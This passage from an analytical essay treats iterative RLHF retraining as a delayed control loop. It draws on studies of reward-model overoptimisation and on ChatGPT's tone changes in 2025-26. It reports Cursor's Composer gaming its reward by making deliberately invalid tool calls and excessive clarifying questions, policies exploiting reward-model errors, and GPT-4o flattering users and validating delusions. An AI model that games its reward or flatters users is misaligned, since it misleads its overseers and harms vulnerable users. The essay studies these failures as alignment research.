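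The lead time in the ordering rule also depends on how often the team makes decisions. If the team waits for the results of one version before deciding what to change in the next, nothing is pending when it decides, so β makes no difference, as with the carpenter and the nail. If it meets every Monday and corrections take six weeks, five earlier decisions are in the supply line at every meeting. By the stability limits for a single shelf, a team that ignored those decisions would get growing swings if it tried to close more than 28.5 percent of the gap each week.

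The published schedules give the intervals between batches or versions, but not how often people decided on corrections, so readers can't calculate L for these teams from the papers alone.

### Options that a brewery lacks

Developers can shorten the wait for information by measuring a correction's effect while the correction is still in the pipeline, before users see it. Cursor's team runs every new version through a set of tests and releases it only if there are no significant regressions.

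The tests help only with faults they can detect. In one of them, a reward model trained to judge responses in users' conversations rated the twelfth version of Meta's character model above the previous version 70.7 percent of the time, compared with a usual 50 to 65 percent. With real users, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation. A second reward model, for conversations inside the company, had rated the new version higher only 43.7 percent of the time. They now treat such a disagreement between the reward models as a warning.

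Developers can also discard a bad version and keep the old one. This protects users but doesn't empty the supply line, because the labels and instructions behind the bad version will also shape the next one unless somebody removes them. The old fault also returns with the old version, so a team that looks only at the released model sees the original gap again and has a reason to order another correction.

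Cancelling an order can also be difficult. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes buyers who reach the last weeks of a contract and have to keep collecting comparisons of responses from models they no longer trust. They don't have to train on that data, but collecting it uses money and time that could have gone into a better correction.

Developers who overcorrect can order a correction in the opposite direction, while a shop with a surplus can only stop ordering. Waiting is also safer for developers. The shop loses stock every week as customers buy beer, but a released model's weights stay the same until the next release, so the fault usually doesn't get worse while a correction is pending. Users do have to put up with it for longer.

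### Corrections of unknown size

Nobody knows in advance how much 2,000 new comparisons will change a reward model, or even in which direction, whereas a brewer who orders 20 cases eventually gets all 20.

Nie and colleagues tried to reduce the number of emojis in their model's responses by removing all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so it could no longer favour them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, whereas a team that assumed the fix would work fully would have expected a fall. Nie and colleagues explain that a policy tends to copy the style of earlier messages in a conversation, and those messages contained emojis.

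The ordering rule shows what happens when corrections are stronger than expected. Let u be the effect that the team expects from a new correction, and U the total effect it expects from everything pending. Under the rule, u = α × (gap − βU). If every correction is really g times as strong, multiplying both sides by g gives the real effect:

$$g\,u = (g\alpha)\left(\text{gap} - \frac{\beta}{g}\,(g\,U)\right)$$

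The team therefore behaves like one that knows the true size of its corrections but has an adjustment fraction of gα and a supply-line weight of β/g. If corrections are twice as strong as the team expects (g = 2), a team with α = 0.5 and β = 1 gets the same results as a team that knows the true size and has α = 1 and β = 0.5.

In the refusal example, this team counts every pending correction, but refusals still fall from 52 to 29.5 by week 8. That overshoots the target of 40 by 10.5 points, compared with 15 for the team that ignored its pending corrections. The swings then fade slowly. If corrections are only half as strong as expected, the team takes longer to reach the target but doesn't overshoot.

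Waiting for each correction to take effect helps, but swings still grow if gα exceeds 2, for example when a team tries to close the whole gap and its correction is three times as strong as intended. A team that waits can at least see what its last correction did and adjust its estimate of g before ordering the next.

Unlike the beer in the beer game, a policy also changes in response to the correction. Cursor's team used to discard training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In another case, Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits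 fell until the team noticed and changed the reward.

The model in the second case asked too many questions because the reward never penalized excessive ones. This looks like a good correction that went too far, since asking a question before a risky edit is often sensible, but even a team with a perfect record of its pending corrections would have had this problem.

### Several groups and one fault

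At a large AI developer, one group may write labelling instructions, another may add safety data and a third may adjust the reward. If all three see the same report about refusals, each may add a fix. If each group responds to the whole gap and counts only its own fixes, the three behave like the property developers. Their combined α is then three times each group's α, and their combined β is one third.

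Companies that build products on the model may add further corrections. A company might prompt the model to refuse less, and keep the prompt after the developer has fixed the problem. The developer doesn't know about that correction, so it can't log it.

A team can easily apply several fixes to one fault. Meta's character model often answered Hindi speakers in English. Nie and colleagues added examples to two stages of policy training and collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model's preference for English. On a difficult test set, failures fell from 75 percent to 1.5 percent. These fixes carried hardly any risk of overshoot, since users who write in Hindi rarely want an answer in English. The same combination would be riskier for refusals or friendliness, where the right amount lies between the extremes.

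### A chain or a single loop

Retraining a reward model is better compared with the overshoot at one shop than with the growing swings in the beer game. A correction passes through the reward model to the policy, and the same team reads the result and decides what to do next, so this is a single control loop with a long delay. In the beer game, swings grow because each player reacts to the previous player's orders. The stages of retraining mostly don't work this way, since a reward model doesn't hold a stock of judgements or order more when it runs short.

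Some amplification occurs between stages. A reward model may score friendly responses slightly higher, and training can turn that into a very friendly policy. But this is overoptimisation, which can happen in a single round with no fluctuating orders. A bullwhip ratio would also be hard to define, because the stages don't share a unit. Sterman could compare the factory's orders with the retailer's because both were counted in cases, but there is no obvious way to divide the variance of a policy's refusal rate by the variance of a labelling instruction.

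A real bullwhip effect is more plausible in the market for labels, where a developer orders comparisons from a vendor who has to recruit and train labellers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions discounts on the first batches, weekly deliveries in batches, and vendors who deliver what they promised only under threat of legal action. Promotions, batching and unreliable supply are familiar operational causes of amplification. The swings would be in the vendor's workload, though, and wouldn't necessarily carry over to the model's behaviour.

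### Four rounds with simulated labellers

Repeated retraining could in principle make a model worse each time, even without a delay. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a policy against a reward model. In place of human labellers, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions per round. They then trained reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters to reproduce those labels. The policy had 410 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot has.

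This setup makes overoptimisation easy to measure, because the simulated labeller can also score the finished policy. If the small reward model's score keeps rising while the labeller's score falls, the policy is exploiting the small model's mistakes.

In the first round, the labeller's score turned negative once training had moved the policy far from its starting point. Over later rounds, the small reward model matched the labeller more closely, and overoptimisation shrank. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

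Wolf and colleagues compared different ways to carry information from one round to the next.

| Choice | Options compared | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the reward model | Latest round only, equal samples from every round, all data pooled | All data pooled |
| Reward used to train the policy | Latest reward model, or combinations of all of them | Little difference with small reward models |
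| Starting point for the policy | Base policy, previous policy, a blend of the two | Base policy |

The base policy here is the model before any training against a reward model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, the model often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, and its average score from the labeller never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The blend improved steadily on average, but the most overoptimised runs didn't recover with it either.

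Another difference from the beer game, where a surplus eventually sells, is that a policy trained too far may not recover when the reward improves. The option to restart is therefore valuable, but every restart discards whatever useful training the previous policy had received.

Pooling could have worked by giving the reward model more data or by making each new batch a smaller share of the total, which is similar to making smaller corrections. The equal samples also limited the newest data to a quarter of the total by round four, but they kept the total size constant and did worse than pooling. The larger dataset therefore seems to have mattered more than the smaller share.

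The Llama 2 team reached a similar conclusion by accident. The third version of their model, trained only on responses from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems. For later versions they added the best responses from all earlier ones, which they say fixed the problem, though they give no figures.

Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that repeated correction can settle when each correction uses up-to-date information. They can't show what a delay would do, because every round's labels describe the latest policy and arrive before the next round begins. Also, nobody decides how large a correction to make, and the labeller applies the same standard throughout, so no manager can panic, forget a pending fix or write a stricter instruction.

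Their appendix also explains why convergence isn't guaranteed even without a delay. Under an earlier theorem, repeated rounds of retraining converge if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning can break this condition, since a slightly different reward sometimes leads to a very different policy. In the refusal example, this would correspond to a large and unpredictable g.

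### When the policy supplies the training data

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are more pessimistic. In repeated retraining, the policy generates the responses from which the next reward model learns. Gauthier and colleagues show mathematically that the full effect of changing the policy includes both the change in the current reward and the change in how the next reward model will score responses. Ordinary training leaves out the second effect because it treats the current reward model as fixed.

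Gauthier and colleagues describe the resulting problem as a chase. Suppose the reward model overrates long answers. The policy learns to write long answers, and retraining the reward model on those answers may lower the scores it gives them. But by then the policy has already learned to produce another kind of response that the reward model overrates. In the worst case, which Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse, retraining reinforces the mistakes that the policy exploits.

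The closest parallel in the earlier experiments is the multiplier in the capital investment game, where players overlooked how their own orders raised demand. Gauthier and colleagues' policies similarly fail to account for the side effects of their own behaviour, and this can happen even when no one loses track of a correction.

The proposed remedy adds an estimate of the missing part to the reward. In the practical version, this estimate is based on how the reward model's latest update changed its preference between two responses. If the update shifted the preference against a response, the method lowers that response's reward further, on the assumption that the reward model still overrates it.

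Gauthier and colleagues first tested this in simulations where they knew the true quality of every action. With a small neural network as the reward model, the policy improved at first under ordinary retraining, then drifted away from the best action. With the corrected method, it ended close to the best action. The test favoured the corrected method because the correction here used the true quality, which developers wouldn't know.

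They also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters for 500 steps, using another language model in place of human judges. They then asked the trained models 817 questions designed to test truthfulness and used a third language model to compare the answers.

| Compared with ordinary retraining | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction that uses the judge's true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
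| Practical correction | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The practical correction's advantage is small. Its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The p-value also reflects only the variation between questions, not between training runs, because Gauthier and colleagues used one fixed random seed for training.

Gauthier and colleagues' results conflict less with those of Wolf and colleagues than the word "collapse" implies. In their simulations, using a larger reward model and keeping the full history of training data each largely eliminated the problem. Enlarging the store of recent data from 1 example to 500 didn't reliably help. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling all their data and restarting the policy. Both papers suggest that a team gets into trouble when it keeps training the same policy with a reward model that was trained on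 too little data.

Like Wolf and colleagues' experiment, these simulations have no human managers and no reporting delay. The reward model lags slightly behind the policy, but nobody orders a new correction while an earlier one is pending. The simulations also don't show the swings of the beer game. One of Gauthier and colleagues' plots appears to show the policy oscillating, but they point out that the policy's true quality didn't oscillate.

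Retraining can also fail because the system explores too little and gets stuck at a poor result. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, by Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, models an AI system that learns from users who adapt to it, and assumes that the system and its users have the same goal. Every version of the model has some chance of this failure, and in some versions the system ends up worse than it started. A team that saw its model get worse after several rounds of retraining would have to rule out insufficient exploration before blaming its own overcorrections.

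### Keeping a log of pending fixes

The simplest way for a team to count its supply line is to write it down. A log would list each correction, how far it has got and how much the team expects it to change the behaviour. In the refusal example, it might look like this in week 4:

| Pending correction | Decided in | Current stage | Expected change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to prefer helpful answers to medical questions | Week 1 | Labels | −5 |
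| 2,000 comparisons of responses to borderline requests | Week 2 | Reward model | −3 |
| Penalty for standard refusal phrases | Week 3 | Candidate policy | −2 |

The chatbot still refuses 52 requests when the target is 40, but the corrections already in the log are expected to remove 10 of the 12 excess refusals. A team that closes half of the remaining gap would order a correction of 1 point, while a team without the log would order 6. If tests on the candidate policy then show that the penalty removes 4 refusals instead of 2, the logged corrections cover the whole gap, and the team doesn't need to order another.

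No experiment has shown that such a log works for model developers. The best support comes from Haines and Hodges's beer game, where stating the stock and the supply line on the order form lowered costs. But those players knew the size of their pending orders, while the log would contain guesses about each correction's effect. Those guesses could give a team false confidence, so the team needs to update them as each correction moves through the stages.

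Nie and colleagues already do part of this. They track features such as length, formatting and emojis in both the preferred and the rejected responses in their training data, and in the policy's responses after each main stage of training. If the preferred responses contain many more emojis than the rejected ones, they can expect, before training the next version, that it will use more emojis. This gives them a measure of the supply line, but they use it to catch unwanted side effects and don't describe subtracting pending fixes from a gap.

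A log should also cover temporary patches. Someone needs to remove each patch when the slower correction arrives, and this is more likely to happen if the log names a person and a date. Making one person responsible for each behaviour would help when several groups are making fixes, since the person responsible for refusals, for example, would see all the fixes for refusals together.

Making smaller corrections is a cruder safeguard, but it doesn't require a log. Nie and colleagues changed their labelling instructions as little as possible, which they believe kept different batches of data compatible. After the twelfth version failed, they also decided that a reward model should rate a new version above the old one no more than 65 percent of the time, and ideally about 60 percent. This limits how far the policy can move in one round. The next three versions stayed within the limit and engagement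 improved again, but one failure and three successes are weak evidence for setting it at exactly 65 percent.

A team can also wait until each correction has taken effect before ordering another. With a six-week lead time, that allows eight or nine corrections a year. This may be too slow for a dangerous fault, but for a matter of style it could well be faster than correcting, overshooting and correcting back.

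### Measuring β in a retraining team

None of these studies estimates β for teams that retrain models, and there may be no published estimate. The idea that such teams underweight their supply line is therefore an analogy supported by experiments on other tasks.

Nie and colleagues' 15 versions come closest to field evidence. The rate of wrongly refused requests in conversations inside the company rose above 30 percent in the fifth and sixth versions and settled around 20 percent by the fifteenth. Emoji use jumped in the eleventh and twelfth versions and fell after the team changed its instructions and data. Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting and "fundamentally stable and convergent".

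The fading swings would fit a team that counts most of its pending corrections, or one that ignores them but makes small changes. Both peaks lasted for two versions, which could mean that corrections took an extra version to arrive or that the first correction was too weak. The team may also have had little reason to act sooner on the emojis, because the eleventh version raised one measure of engagement by 18.2 percent.

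To estimate β, a researcher would need to know what was pending each time the team made a decision, and how large an effect the team expected. Outsiders mostly see released versions, which also makes it hard to explain ChatGPT's changes of tone since 2025. Even with full records, 15 versions would give a very rough estimate, since 36 decisions per player were often too few in the capital investment game.

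The estimate could also mislead, because a team whose fixes often fail is right to discount them, as a buyer would discount orders from an unreliable supplier. The researcher would have to compare β with the share of the team's earlier corrections that worked, rather than assume it should be 1.

An experiment would be easier to interpret. Researchers could have people who train models manage the refusal rate of a simulated chatbot, with a known delay and corrections of known size. A simple formula could replace the training, so that each player could make dozens of decisions in an hour. Half the players would see a log of their pending corrections, and the rest would have to remember them. Fitting the ordering rule to each player's decisions would give an estimate of that player's β. Comparing the two groups would then show whether the log raised β or only led players to make smaller corrections.

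## ChatGPT's changes of tone since 2025

In April 2025, ChatGPT began flattering people. By August many users found it cold, and OpenAI made it friendlier again within days. A team that forgot about its pending corrections could produce a swing like this. Outsiders can check part of this account because OpenAI publishes dated notes on its changes and has explained in some detail how the April update went wrong.

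### The April update

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, describes a reply that began "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

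OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company builds such updates. Developers test many small changes separately, combine them in one model and evaluate the result. They train the model first on example answers and then through reinforcement learning with a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users.

The April version added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery.

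Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 3 points higher on user ratings. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the frank answer scores 1 point higher overall. If each has half the weight, the flattering answer scores half a point higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard test sets, had experts chat with the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The test results mostly looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but none of the launch tests measured flattery. Some experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't name flattery as the problem. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the experts' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.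 Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a *New York Times* report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model and lost the argument.

OpenAI watched users' reactions for two days, then changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

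### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained its next main model, GPT-5, to flatter less by scoring its answers for flattery and using the score as a reward signal. In early trials with real users, GPT-5 flattered free users 69 percent less often than the latest GPT-4o did, and paying users 75 percent less often.

GPT-5 came out on 7 August, and OpenAI soon received feedback that it was too reserved. The company brought GPT-4o back for paying users on 12 August and made GPT-5's default personality warmer three days later. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question".

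More changes followed, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and its *Model Release Notes* show.

| Date | Model | Change of tone |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o | More flattering, unintentionally |
| 27–29 April | GPT-4o | New system prompt, then return to the previous version |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | Less flattering; many users found it cold |
| 15 August | GPT-5 | Warmer |
| 3 October | GPT-5 Instant | More supportive of users in distress |
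| 12 November | GPT-5.1 | Warmer and more conversational |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and sweeping statements |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers at the end of answers |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More direct, with fewer needless emojis |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer overlong answers |
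| 24 June | GPT-5.5 Instant | More restrained and less formulaic |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | More focused |

On 7 October 2026 OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 more widely in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but its note describes interactive answers and speed, not tone.

The March 2026 change also followed complaints. GPT-5.2 Instant could be overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less 'cringe'*. Entrepreneur reports that some users felt "infantilized" when ChatGPT tried to calm them down, and that some cancelled their subscriptions.

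### Three tests for neglect

A team that neglects its pending corrections should leave three kinds of evidence:

1. It decides on a second correction before it can see what the first one did.
2. It chooses the size of the second correction as if the first didn't exist.
3. The behaviour passes the target in one direction and then in the other, on the same measure.

OpenAI's corrections sometimes overlapped. But the company hasn't published how it chose their size, and no published measure shows ChatGPT's tone crossing a target in both directions, so this isn't a confirmed case of supply-line underweighting.

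### Overlapping corrections

OpenAI had several corrections under way at the end of April 2025. It began the rollback within a day of changing the system prompt, before it could learn much about the new prompt's effects. In its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it was already testing more fixes, revising how it used feedback, and refining its training to reduce flattery.

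Some overlap between corrections was reasonable, because the rollback probably left part of the problem in place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates, as Nolan reports, but the company withdrew only the latest one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, date one of the first signs of the problem to March, when company leaders received puzzling emails from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. A team that counts every pending correction should still order another if it expects a gap to remain.

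Withdrawing a version is much faster than retraining a model, which requires new labels, a new reward model and a new policy. GPT-4o's five major updates came about ten weeks apart on average, but OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the old version. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The GPT-4o rollback was therefore pending only briefly, and OpenAI could observe the restored version for three months before it released GPT-5. The public record doesn't show when the company decided to train GPT-5 against flattery, or whether it adjusted that training after the rollback.

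The August correction doesn't look premature. Users had been talking to GPT-5 for eight days, so OpenAI could already see what it was reacting to.

Early 2026 is a better candidate for supply-line underweighting. On 22 January OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt, and 19 days later it updated the model to sound more measured. If the February version was already in training in January, the two corrections overlapped. But OpenAI may instead have seen the effect of the January change and partly reversed it. Or it may have seen no conflict between the two changes, since an answer can be both conversational and measured.

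The clearest documented overlap involves OpenAI's models increasingly using goblins and gremlins as metaphors, which *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins, and OpenAI found that a reward signal for this personality favoured such words. It removed the signal and filtered the training data. However, it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model showed the same tendency. OpenAI then added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these metaphors.

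OpenAI therefore added the temporary fix before the permanent one had reached users in a new model. The team could have overlooked the pending fix during that delay, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it forgot about either one. Applying both fixes would also do little harm, because it hardly matters if a chatbot mentions goblins too rarely.

### The size of each correction

Suppose 30 of every 100 answers flatter the user, the target is 15, and the team expects a rollback to remove 8. The team then needs to train the next model to remove only 7 more. If it ignores the rollback and trains the model to remove all 15, it will end up with 7 flattering answers, well below the target.

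An outsider could not tell these teams apart without knowing each team's target and the effect it expected from each correction. OpenAI has published neither for its changes to ChatGPT's tone, so GPT-5's lower flattery score could be what its developers wanted or much lower than they intended.

A flattery score used in training comes from the new model's own answers, so it reflects any improvement that other changes have already made. Training against the score therefore doesn't necessarily count a correction twice. But whoever sets the score's weight could forget those other changes and set it too high.

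There is some evidence that OpenAI took its earlier correction into account in August. It described the change as subtle, ran the warmer GPT-5 through the same flattery tests as the original, and reported no increase. A team that had forgotten its work against flattery would have had less reason to run those tests.

### Passing the target in both directions

On OpenAI's fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for flattery and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052. The August check found no rise from that level. OpenAI didn't publish a score for the withdrawn April version, so the size of even the first half of the swing is unknown.

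The complaint about GPT-5 was also about a different quality, warmth, which OpenAI says includes briefly acknowledging a user's circumstances. OpenAI called the April problem sycophancy, which it defines as excessive flattery that can feel insincere. The right amount of insincere flattery may well be zero, and if so, GPT-5 couldn't have had too little of it.

Training against flattery may have reduced warmth as a side effect, much as Composer's reward led it to ask too many questions. If so, the loss of warmth wouldn't have come from ignoring a correction that had yet to take effect.

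A longer pattern in the table looks more like neglect of the supply line. OpenAI made the default tone warmer in August, warmer again in November and more conversational in January, then made it more measured in February. The manager in the 12-unit example also ordered extra several times in a row before cutting back. But that manager's goods were still on the way, while the August and November changes began to reach users within days. Information about users' reactions could still have arrived late, if people need weeks to tire of a chatty model.

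### Other explanations

A behaviour can also swing because a correction is stronger than expected, as in the refusal example. OpenAI could have accounted for every correction already under way and still misjudged how much a new reward signal would change the model.

Users also want opposite tones. When OpenAI announced the warmer GPT-5, one user replied that the model should just dispense information, Tom's Guide reports. A writer at Vice preferred the less flattering ChatGPT and was sceptical of a chattier GPT-5.1. Suppose 40 percent of users want a warmer chatbot and 40 percent want a cooler one. Each change will satisfy one group and annoy the other, so a team that follows the complaints will alternate between warmer and cooler versions even if it accounts for every pending correction.

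OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) acknowledges that people have "strong and varied preferences", and the company has increasingly let users choose ChatGPT's tone. It offered four optional personalities with GPT-5, added more in November, and introduced separate controls for warmth and emojis in December. Users can set their own targets, but OpenAI still has to choose a default.

A flawed measure explains April's change of tone better than neglect of the supply line does. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, guessed that people prefer flattering answers when they compare two side by side, but find them too much when every answer is flattering. If she is right, user ratings and a short trial would push a model past the target in a single release, even with no earlier changes still to take effect. OpenAI similarly says that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

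Combining several changes in one release comes closer to supply-line neglect. OpenAI first judged each change separately, much as the property developers counted only their own buildings. But it then tested the combined model, which the developers couldn't do with their city. The tests missed the problem because they didn't measure flattery. The changes also had different purposes, such as making better use of memory and fresher data.

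The effects of later changes are also hard to separate. OpenAI removed all its older models from ChatGPT's menu when it released GPT-5, as Surge AI notes, so some users may have been complaining about losing a familiar model. In September 2025, the company began testing a system that could send emotional messages to a different model, according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). A user could therefore notice a new tone even though the default model hadn't changed.

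Complaints are a poor measure of how much ChatGPT's tone changed. Satisfied users have little reason to post, and Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that people have become attached to ChatGPT's personality and rebel when it changes. Users could therefore protest a change in either direction, even one that brought the model closer to OpenAI's target.

OpenAI's goal for ChatGPT may also have changed. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Slashdot. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. GPT-5.1, which was warmer by default, came out the next month. The timing doesn't prove that the memo led to the warmer tone. But if OpenAI had started giving more weight to daily use, it may have chosen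 to make ChatGPT warmer while fully aware of its earlier corrections.
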